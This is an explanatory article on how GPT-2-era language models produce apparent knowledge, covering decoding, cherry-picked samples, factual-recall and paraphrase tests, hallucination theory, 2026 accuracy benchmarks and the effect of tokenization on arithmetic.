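# Apparent knowledge, chess and calculus in GPT-2-era language models, and the external checking of their answers

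## What GPT-2 was and why a few good outputs misled

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far. The AI company OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and released the full version that November. OpenAI trained it only to predict text from the web. Even so, in 2019 and 2020 GPT-2 and similar networks appeared to answer trivia questions, do sums, play chess and solve calculus problems. Some of the outputs were very good, but closer tests showed that accuracy varied with the wording of a question, with small changes to a problem, and from one try to the next.

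The results came from three different systems. GPT-2 as OpenAI released it produced the factual answers and the arithmetic. The chess came from GPT-2 after further training on written game records. The calculus came from a separate, smaller network that other researchers trained only on mathematics. That network is a transformer like GPT-2, meaning that each prediction draws on all the text in view, but it shares none of GPT-2's training.

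### Design and training data

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the OpenAI paper on GPT-2 by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four models of the same design, ranging from 117 million to 1,542 million (about 1.5 billion) parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers called only the largest model GPT-2, but people later used the name for all four, so it is worth checking which size a given test used.

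The team built the training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links with at least 3 "karma", Reddit's measure of user approval. After removing duplicates and cleaning the data, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText. They removed every Wikipedia page because many test sets draw on Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret. Three karma is a sign that somebody found a page interesting or funny, but no one marked the statements in WebText as true or false.

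GPT-2 processes and generates text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a symbol or a group of digits. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and anything earlier has no effect on what it generates next.

### One prediction, step by step

The probability of a whole text breaks down into a product of next-token probabilities. For a text made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ,

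p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". This holds for any sequence whatever. GPT-2's contribution is an estimate of each factor on the right.

The scientist and author Gary Marcus, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), tested GPT-2 with prompts such as "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent".

1. A small program cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary.
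2. The network takes in these numbers and computes a score, u, for every one of the 50,257 tokens.
3. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token i is exp(uᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ) over the whole vocabulary.
4. A selection rule picks one token. In Marcus's trial it was "Greek".
5. The program adds that token to the end of the text and goes back to step 2.

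Whatever connects Athens and Greece is stored in GPT-2's parameters, and the model learned it because the words occur together in WebText. No step in this loop looks up either place.

Training uses the same computation on text that already exists. According to *GPT-2*, the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the training target is the input text itself, shifted by one token. At each position, training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the document. Suppose 70% of the pages that contain the phrase "the capital of Australia is" complete it with Canberra and 30% with Sydney. A model would get the best possible training score on that phrase by giving Canberra a probability of 70% and Sydney 30%, and would score worse if it gave Canberra, the correct answer, 100%.

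So GPT-2's output tends to be true only to the extent that the people who wrote its training pages tended to write true things. This influence is strong for well-known facts, since most people who write about them get them right. It is weaker for obscure facts and hardly applies to fiction. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation, which Hugging Face quotes, that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction". For GPT-2's most famous output, the prompt was the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model continued it in competent newspaper prose, with a quoted biologist and "four-horned" unicorns, which is the kind of continuation the training objective rewards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model, also listed similar errors that the prompts had not called for, such as descriptions of fires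 burning under water.

### Choosing the token

Step 4 does not specify how to pick the next token, and the method affects the output. Suppose for simplicity that only "Greek", "English" and "Latin" can follow "fluent", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "Greek" here and produces the same text every time it is given the same prompt. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one run in ten produces "Latin". Users can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which divides every score by a number t before the softmax. At t = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as t approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Another common adjustment, top-k sampling, discards all but the k most probable tokens and rescales the rest. With k = 2, "Latin"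 is discarded and the probability of "Greek" rises to two thirds.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token in many ways, and retains those with the highest total probability. It can therefore find a text that is very probable overall even if its first token was not the most probable one. It returns a ranked list of candidates, so it suits problems where somebody can check several answers.

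In open-ended writing, a language model does badly both when it searches for the most probable text and when it samples from every possible token. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave the unicorn opening to the 762-million-parameter model. Beam search with 32 partial texts kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent talk of cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". They blame the second failure on the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up often enough to derail a text. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, so the number of candidates varies with the context. Wolfram (2023), in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does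 It Work?*, found a similar difference with the smallest GPT-2. Always choosing the top word soon led to confused repetition, while random choice gave five different texts on five runs.

The decoding method can also change a model's apparent knowledge. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first sentence and a half of the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 reproduced the speech. Under sampling, it copied the speech for a while and then drifted into text in a similar style, typically within 100 to 200 tokens. The parameters were the same in both cases, but a tester who saw only one output would conclude either that GPT-2 had memorized the speech or that it had learned only a rough version, depending on the decoding method.

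### Zero-shot use and fine-tuning

One of the two main ways to get GPT-2 to perform a task was zero-shot use, in which nobody trains the model on examples of the task and the user writes a prompt whose natural continuation would be the answer. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article, because people on the web write that before a short version. Removing this hint lowered the score from about 21 by 6.4 points on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, so even in OpenAI's own tests the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. For trivia questions and translation, they also put a few solved examples in the prompt. They called this zero-shot because the model's parameters did not change, but most researchers would now call it few-shot.

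Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on a narrower body of text, with the same objective of predicting the next token. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which let a user ask for a review with a given star rating. The same procedure can be applied to chess games written out as lists of moves, since these are also text. The resulting model predicts what tends to come next in game records, and whether that amounts to playing chess has to be tested.

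### How selection inflates an impression

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, most outsiders could judge it only by the samples on the company's web page. OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking" in a footnote and said that a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the outputs were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do poorly on technical or esoteric ones. An archived copy of OpenAI's *Better Language Models and Their Implications* shows the number of tries for each sample. Three were first tries, the unicorn story took 10, and an acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy took 25.

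A little probability shows how much difference this makes. If one output is good with probability p, then all of k independent outputs are bad with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and at least one is good with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the chance of at least one good answer is 83%. A system that fails seven times out of ten therefore appears to succeed more than eight times out of ten if readers see only the best of five tries. The effect compounds over a longer piece. In an interview of five questions, the chance that every answer is good is about 1 in 400 if the editor prints the first answer each time, and about 40% if the editor prints the best of five. The formula also helps interpret OpenAI's labels. For an even chance of at least one success, p needs to be only about 7% with ten tries and under 3% with 25.

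The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so it is a mistake to put an average into it. If GPT-2 succeeds 60% of the time on half of a set of questions and never on the other half, the average is still 0.3. But the best of five tries succeeds on only 49% of the questions, because extra tries don't help with questions it never gets right. Repetition doesn't help greedy decoding either, since every try gives the same output.

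The best-known example appeared in *The Economist*. For *The World in 2020*, its annual issue on the year ahead, the journalist Tom Standage put questions to GPT-2 and published the answers as an interview. Marcus dates the interview to December 2019, but *Can Artificial Intelligence Predict the Future?* (Diana, 2019) had already pointed readers to it on 26 November. The introduction called the answers "unedited". According to Marcus in The Gradient, *The Economist* left out four less coherent or less funny answers for each one it printed. Standage himself wrote in a Medium post, quoted in Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really “Interview” an AI?* (2020), that he had picked "the most coherent, interesting or amusing of the five responses" to each question.

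Mind Matters, an outlet generally hostile to large claims for AI, called the presentation dishonest. That seems too strong, given that the article linked to Standage's account of the method, if only at the very bottom. But a reader who stopped at "unedited" would not have known that a person had discarded four in five of GPT-2's answers. Standage was acting as a checker, a person or system that tests proposed answers without having to produce them. Marcus goes further and credits the interview's coherence to the reporter rather than to GPT-2. This is half right. GPT-2 wrote every answer that appeared, and Standage could choose only from what it had produced. He added reliability, which readers naturally attributed to the model. He was checking for coherence and wit, which an editor can see at a glance, but nobody could yet tell whether a forecast for 2020 was correct.

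Producing several answers and keeping the best is acceptable if people report that they did so. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, about GPT-2's successor, called it "a legitimate approach, if you do it consistently", and suggested saving the rejected outputs so that others could see how good the generator was on its own.

Selection can also mislead in the other direction, because anyone who wants to show that a model is hopeless can collect its worst outputs. A single failure is weak evidence, since, as the blog post *GPT-3* (2020) points out, it shows only that one prompt did not work. Much of Marcus's article lists individual failures, but he also reports an accuracy of about 20.6% on his own pilot benchmark, which is stronger evidence than the anecdotes.

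### Tests that selection cannot flatter

The case studies below use five kinds of test, each of which limits a person's freedom to choose what to show.

- Accuracy on a whole question set. The tester fixes the questions in advance and counts every answer. The set has to be fairly large: at a true accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 questions and about 20 with five.
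- Repeated tries. The tester samples many answers to one prompt and reports the share that are right, which estimates p directly. Marcus gave GPT-2 a prompt about a man from Delphi, stating that Delphi is in Greece, and asked for the man's most likely language. Three tries gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".
- Rewording. The question keeps its meaning and changes its form. If the answer changes too, the first success owed something to the phrasing.
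- Small changes to the problem. Here the correct answer may change, and the tester looks at whether the output changes with it. When Marcus replaced Athens with Rome or Shanghai, GPT-2 named a suitable language. When he tried five smaller places, only one of the five fitted the pattern; for Mykonos, a Greek island, the output was "Creole".
- Material unlike the training data. A correct answer to a question that occurs on thousands of web pages may be plain recall. Radford and colleagues looked for this by counting how many eight-word sequences from common test sets also appeared in WebText, and found an average of 3.2%. Such a count catches copied wording, but it misses the same fact in other words.

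Marcus's examples of small places show how these tests can overlap. Replacing Athens with Mykonos is a small change, but Mykonos presumably appears far less often in WebText, so the answer "Creole" could reflect either a fragile method or a lack of data. To tell the two apart, a tester has to vary the problem while keeping its familiarity roughly constant. This is hard with facts about the world and much easier with sums and integrals, because anyone can generate new problems.

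## Factual questions: what GPT-2 recalled and what it guessed

Radford and colleagues tested factual recall in the paper that introduced GPT-2, and GPT-2 did badly. They used Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches paired with answers from Wikipedia. The test was closed-book, so GPT-2 had to answer from its parameters alone.

The researchers put a few example questions and answers in the prompt so that the model would continue a new question with a short answer in the same style. They scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the answer has the same wording as a reference answer. The largest GPT-2 model got 4.1% of the questions right, 5.3 times as many as the smallest of the four models, which puts the smallest at roughly 0.8%. The smallest did no better than a trivial program that returns the most common answer for each type of question (who, what, where and so on),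 which gets 1.0%. Systems that first searched for relevant documents and then extracted an answer scored 30 to 50%.

Some of this gap comes from the test conditions. Exact match is a strict measure, and the researchers had removed Wikipedia, the source of the reference answers, from WebText. The questions are also hard. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of them under the same conditions as GPT-2. A footnote gives his score as 17, then corrects it to 14. That is still more than three times GPT-2's score.

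### The 30 most confident answers

Radford and colleagues also printed the 30 answers to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of each answer's tokens. These probabilities range from 83.4%, for Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, down to 45.2%. Of the 30 answers, 22 are right, including Einstein for the theory of relativity, Mark Shuttleworth for the founder of the Ubuntu project and the Tiber for the river in Rome. None of the 30 questions appears in WebText, according to the paper's count of shared eight-word sequences, but the facts needed to answer them surely do.

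The scoring marked these eight answers wrong:

| Question, shortened | GPT-2's answer | Probability | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common blood type in Sweden | A | 70.6% | Type A (see below) |
| Largest US state by land area | California | 59.2% | Alaska |
| How green algae reproduce | Parthenogenesis | 56.5% | Several ways, sexual and asexual |
| State on Montana's western boundary | Montana | 52.3% | Idaho |
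| Actor playing Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones* | Peter Dinklage | 52.1% | Liam Cunningham |
| Who appoints the Federal Reserve chair | Janet Yellen | 51.5% | The US president |
| Most MVP awards in the NBA | Michael Jordan | 50.2% | Kareem Abdul-Jabbar |
| Actor playing John Connor in the first *Terminator* | Arnold Schwarzenegger | 45.2% | Nobody: the character is not yet born |

The Swedish answer looks like a scoring error, since type A is the most common group there. Most of the others are the right kind of thing, and are names that often occur near the other words in the question. Yellen chaired the Federal Reserve until February 2018, and WebText contains no links from after December 2017, so many of its pages must have put her name next to "chair of the Federal Reserve". The word "appoints" changes the answer completely, but had too little effect on GPT-2's prediction. "Montana" is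 an even plainer case, because the question calls for a US state and mentions one, and GPT-2 repeated it.

Radford and colleagues noticed a similar shortcut when they tested GPT-2 on reading comprehension. Given a document and a question beginning with "who", the model often simply answered with a name from the document.

The same kind of association can produce right answers. One of the 22 is Chernobyl, for the nuclear plant that "blew up in Russia". Chernobyl is in Ukraine, but it is associated with "nuclear", "blew up" and "Russia", and the answer was scored as correct. Likewise, Sigmund Freud is the correct founder of psychoanalysis, but GPT-2 could have produced his name from the word "psychoanalysis" alone. To find out whether the rest of the question matters, a tester has to change it so that the most strongly associated name is wrong, as it happened to be in the question about the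 Federal Reserve.

### What calibration offers

GPT-2 could be right 22 times out of 30 despite an overall accuracy of 4.1% because it was much more accurate on the questions where its probability was highest. Radford and colleagues report 63.1% accuracy on the top 1% of questions by probability. Those questions contribute only 0.63 percentage points to the overall score. The remaining 3.5 points come from the other 99% of questions, so GPT-2 got about 3.5% of those right. Its knowledge was concentrated in a small group of famous facts, and its probabilities were a decent way to identify them.

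The researchers called GPT-2 well calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 60% of the answers it gives a 60% probability should be correct. The list of 30 allows a rough check. The mean probability is about 59%, so a perfectly calibrated model would get 17.7 right on average. GPT-2 got 22, about 1.7 standard deviations more, so its probabilities here were, if anything, too low. This may be because GPT-2 has to divide its probability between different ways of writing the same answer, such as "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin".

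The order within the list is a weaker guide. GPT-2 got nine of the top ten right, five of the next ten and eight of the last ten, with mean probabilities of 74%, 55% and 47%. Groups of ten are too small to judge calibration well, but the results show that a user shouldn't read much into the difference between 55% and 47%.

Calibration gives a user reason to ignore most of GPT-2's answers. Suppose a program showed an answer only when its probability was above 50%, and otherwise displayed "I don't know". On this question set it would show 21 answers, of which 14 would count as right. That is much less misleading than a system that is wrong 96% of the time, but it answers almost nothing. The user also couldn't tell from the probabilities which seven of the 21 were wrong. And most people who tried GPT-2 never saw the probabilities, only the text, in which "Janet Yellen" looks as certain as "Charles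 Darwin".

### Places and languages

In The Gradient, Marcus also tested GPT-2 with prompts about places and their languages, without a fixed question set. GPT-2 named suitable languages for Athens, Rome and Shanghai. For Rio de Janeiro it gave Portuguese, but added Spanish and "many of the local languages". Of the five smaller places, it was right only about Figueres, in Spain, for which it gave Spanish. It gave Creole for Mykonos, English for Hamburg, and Spanish for both Cleveland and Trenton.

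Marcus's count is fair if the prompt is read as a question about the main language of a place, but GPT-2's task was to continue a piece of English text. Few people from Cleveland would write that they speak fluent English, while many might mention that they speak Spanish. Someone from Hamburg who is writing in English might well say that they speak it fluently. Only "Creole" is hard to defend as a continuation. So this probe doesn't separate whether GPT-2 had stored the fact from whether the prompt required it.

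The Delphi prompt avoids most of that trouble because it specifies that the answer should be the language the man "most likely speaks". Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic" are all languages, or at least resemble the names of languages, so the answers differed but were of the same kind. Marcus reports that answers varied like this on essentially every question he examined.

These were informal tests on public websites that ran GPT-2. Marcus printed one continuation for each of nine places and three for Delphi, and did not report the decoding settings. One success in three tries for Delphi is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. The variation between answers also depends on sampling. Still, the three different answers show that GPT-2 did not assign nearly all its probability to Greek, even with Greece in the prompt.

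### Negated and reworded prompts

Researchers ran much larger tests of this kind in the same period, but mostly on other models. Many used BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT can use the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-2 uses only the words before it. The results are therefore some evidence about networks trained on raw text in those years, but only indirect evidence about GPT-2.

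Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested two sizes of BERT, two versions of an older model called ELMo, and Transformer-XL. They took existing factual statements with a missing word, such as "Birds can ___", and inserted a negation into each, producing 42,867 negated statements. The word that makes a statement true should normally make its negation false, so a model that took account of "not" would rarely rank the same word first for both.

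The models often gave the same first choice with and without the negation. The largest group consisted of 20,006 facts with one answer per subject, such as who owns a car brand. On these, BERT-large's first choices matched in 45% of cases, and those of one version of ELMo matched in 89%. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and "fly" was slightly more probable after "cannot".

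A plausible reason is that people rarely write sentences like "Platonism is not named after Aristotle", so the training text gives a model few examples of how to complete a negated statement. Kassner and Schütze suspected this, and trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. It reproduced about 90% of the statements it had seen but got only about 20% right on new ones that followed from the same patterns. After fine-tuning on statements labeled true or false, it classified every new statement correctly, so the network could learn negation but had not learned it from predicting missing words.

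Their other experiment put a misleading word in front of statements that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can", it answered "talk". On 7,034 facts, a randomly chosen word lowered accuracy from 100% to 78%, and a wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly lowered it to 40%. Even with 20 neutral sentences between the misleading word and the statement, accuracy was only 59%. GPT-2's answer "Montana" similarly repeated a word from the question.

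Kassner and Schütze also looked for a probability threshold that would separate right answers to the positive statements from wrong answers to the negated ones, and found none. This limits how far the encouraging calibration results generalize, since a model's probabilities may be a decent guide on ordinary questions but a poor one on negated questions.

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested models on statements reworded without changing their meaning. They wrote 328 patterns for 38 relations, an average of nearly nine wordings each. For example, a television series "premiered on" a network or "originally aired on" it. Students who checked a sample agreed in 95.5% of cases that the wordings were paraphrases. The team then tested four types of model, all BERT or close relatives of it, on the 31 relations that allow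 only one correct answer.

They defined consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer, whether or not the answer is right. A relation with eight wordings has 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs for each fact. To make the task easier, they let the models choose only among the possible answers for each relation, so a model asked for a network could not answer "television".

| Model | Right on the standard wording | Right on at least one wording | Right on all wordings | Consistency |
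|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 65.7% | 29.5% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 60.1% | 22.5% | 56.3% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 58.8% | 23.8% | 52.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 23.2% | 23.1% | 100% |

These figures are averages over relations that vary widely, with standard deviations of 20 points or more in most cases. A tester who tried every wording and kept the best result could report that BERT-large had 66% of the facts, while one who required the right answer every time would report 30%. The same selection effect occurred in *The Economist*'s interview, with repeated tries instead of different wordings.

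The bottom row shows that a program can be consistent without being accurate. It always gives the most common answer, so it never contradicts itself, but it is wrong more than three times out of four. In real models, though, consistency and accuracy are related. Where BERT-large got a fact right on at least one wording, its answers agreed 65% of the time, compared with 48% where it never got the fact right. Elazar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is more consistent when it has the knowledge, though 65% would still be far too low for a database.

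### Fine-tuning and larger models

Closed-book models later scored far higher than GPT-2's 4.1%. In 2020, Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer at Google fine-tuned T5, a family of transformers with up to 11 billion parameters, to answer questions without consulting documents. Larger models did better, and the best answered roughly a third of Natural Questions correctly. That was within the 30 to 50% range that Radford and colleagues had given for systems that looked answers up.

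GPT-2 had none of this question-answering practice and about a seventh of the parameters, so its low score reflects its size and training as well as the basic method of storing facts in parameters. The objection is a good one for accuracy but weaker for the results on rewording, because a model can become more accurate on one set of questions without its answers agreeing across paraphrases. In Elazar and colleagues' tests, consistency rose only a little with size, from 58.5% for the smaller BERT to 61.1% for the larger.

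### Why models guess

Much larger models still produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, which has more than 600 billion parameters and is some 400 times the size of GPT-2. They asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong, which is very similar to the Delphi result.

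Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of training. The first, the one GPT-2 went through, fits a model to a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model that gives a date for one of those is almost certain to be wrong.

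They turn this into a lower bound. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E the number of wrong answers available for each question, N the number of training examples, and δ a measure of how far the model is from being calibrated. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, E is 364. Suppose N is 100 million and 20% of the examples are facts that appear once. The correction terms are then about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time. This holds even if every statement in the training text is true.

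The role of δ is surprising because it means that good calibration goes along with errors. The training objective pushes δ toward zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its score by rescaling its probabilities. A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but then it no longer matches the statistics of its training text. So the result does not show that hallucination is inevitable in every system, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers only from a database of questions and answers, and declines everything else, would never hallucinate.

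This explanation fits the obscure questions that make up most of Natural Questions, and perhaps Mykonos. It does not fit "Montana", because the fact that Idaho lies west of Montana appears on many web pages. Kalai and colleagues have a separate category for errors where a model had the data to learn a pattern but failed to capture it. Their example is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", where DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model that spelled the word out first got the correct answer, 1. The mistakes about Montana and the Federal Reserve look closer to this kind of error.

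The second stage is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. GPT-2 never had this training, which can damage calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers also have an incentive to produce models that guess, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under those rules, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer.

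Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so it pays to answer only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

GPT-2's results show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. With t = 0.5, a mistake loses one point. The program that answered only above 50% probability would score 14 − 7 = 7 points, while GPT-2 as tested, answering everything, would lose about 92 points for every 100 questions. Ordinary accuracy scoring reverses the order, because the cautious program gets only 14 questions right. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark rules are the main reason modern models guess, but this is less certain than the arithmetic.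 They support it with a proof about the best strategy and a survey of benchmarks, not by training models under different rules.

### Factual accuracy in 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, runs a closed-book benchmark called AA-Omniscience that separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The benchmark's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

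By that measure, models differed widely in June 2026. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) quoted rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an openly licensed Chinese model. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's newest model had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis had updated the benchmark by then, so the comparison with June is rough.

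The 4.2% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that answered 45% of the questions correctly would therefore be wrong on only about 2.3% of them and would decline the other 53% or so. These are difficult questions, and a model that declines half of them is behaving much as the cautious version of GPT-2 would have, except that it also answers nearly half correctly.

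Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam also uses repeated tries, measuring how often a model gets easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best score in December was 92.4%, by a model from one of Google's rivals. This scoring is demanding because a model that is right 99% of the time on each try has only a 90% chance of getting through ten independent tries without a mistake. Still, even the best model was sometimes wrong on questions chosen for being easy.

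Chatbots do worse on some everyday questions, even when they can look up the answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reported that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On voting questions, the share of inaccurate or outdated answers was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

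The study also asked about candidates and campaigns, and across all its questions only 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Questions about voting dates and rules are hard because the answers differ from state to state and change between elections. They also differ from the Natural Questions test because these systems were not relying on their parameters alone. Their roughly 152,000 answers contained about 1.57 million citations, or about ten per answer. Some of the errors may come from outdated pages or from careless use of good ones.

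The national radio network NPR reported the findings in November, in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes that story and includes Anthropic's objection that part of the study had used Claude's programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar.

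Other studies that year gave higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The studies used different questions and defined a bad answer differently. An incomplete answer counts as bad in one but may pass in another, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error, so none of these figures is a reliable error rate for chatbots in general. But some of the individual mistakes were serious. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

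## Counting, arithmetic and school mathematics

In October 2019 Marcus pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 had trouble with counting, and he later published two examples in The Gradient. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another. GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". In the other, someone has four plates and puts one cookie on each. GPT-2 gave the total as 24, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling".

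In ordinary text, a phrase like "the total number is" almost always comes before a number, so a model can learn to put one there without doing arithmetic. Choosing the right number requires adding two and one, and there is no sign that GPT-2 did this. The cookie answer reads like part of a recipe, where two dozen is a common quantity, so the word "cookies" may have influenced it more than the four plates did. GPT-2 made the same kind of mistake when it said that Janet Yellen appoints the Federal Reserve chair.

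According to Marcus, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed the problem as a quirk of numbers, which the network had not specifically learned to handle. Marcus answered that GPT-2 made similar errors with animals, objects and locations. When the right answer was among the things mentioned in the prompt, GPT-2 sometimes picked it but failed more than half the time. Marcus also gave GPT-2 the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, followed by "therefore A is bigger than". In one try, GPT-2 completed the sentence with "B", which is true but only repeats the first premise.

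These examples suggest that GPT-2 had general difficulty keeping track of what a text describes. But LeCun could be right that numbers were an additional weakness, and later research found several reasons why they might be.

### Two-digit sums by model size

The best evidence on how well a model of GPT-2's size could add comes from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, using a design close to GPT-2's and more text. The researchers generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten arithmetic tasks and counted only exact answers as correct. For two-digit addition, they drew both numbers from 0 to 99 and asked, for example, "What is 48 plus 76?" The prompt contained zero, one or 50 solved examples.

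| GPT-3 version | Parameters | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 125 million | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Large | 760 million | 0.7% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| XL | 1.3 billion | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 1.1% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| 13B | 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| 175B | 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |

The XL version is closest in size to the largest GPT-2. Without examples, it did no better on two-digit addition than a program that always answered "99", which would get 1% of the problems right because 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of numbers add up to 99. It got 2.1% on two-digit multiplication, but always answering "0" would get 2.0%, because at least one of the numbers is zero in about 2% of problems. With 50 examples, it reached 4.5% on addition, which is still low but clearly better than a fixed guess.

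The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same kind of sum was 15%, 73% or 56%, depending only on how many solved examples the prompt contained. The largest model was reliable on two-digit addition, but even with examples it correctly answered only about 80% of three-digit additions, 9% of five-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications.

### One addition, worked by hand

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why arithmetic is hard for language models: irregular tokens, carrying, and the rarity of some numbers in the training text. Adding 2249 and 2251 by the school method shows where each could cause errors.

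1. Units: 9 + 1 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
2. Tens: 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
3. Hundreds: 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.
4. Thousands: 2 + 2 = 4.

The answer is 4500. The method works because the digits line up in columns, but GPT-2's tokens do not. The AI blogger Beren (2024), in *Integer tokenization is now much less insane*, reports that GPT-2 splits 2249 into 2 and 249, but 2251 into 225 and 1. The blog post *bpe blues +* gives the split of 4500 as 4 and 500. GPT-2 therefore has to work with something like

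2 | 249 + 225 | 1 = 4 | 500

To add the units of 2249 and 2251, the model has to combine the 9 at the end of the token 249 with the 1, which is a token by itself. It also has to learn that the token 2 means two thousand here, although it could mean two or twenty elsewhere. The number between them, 2250, splits differently again, into 22 and 50.

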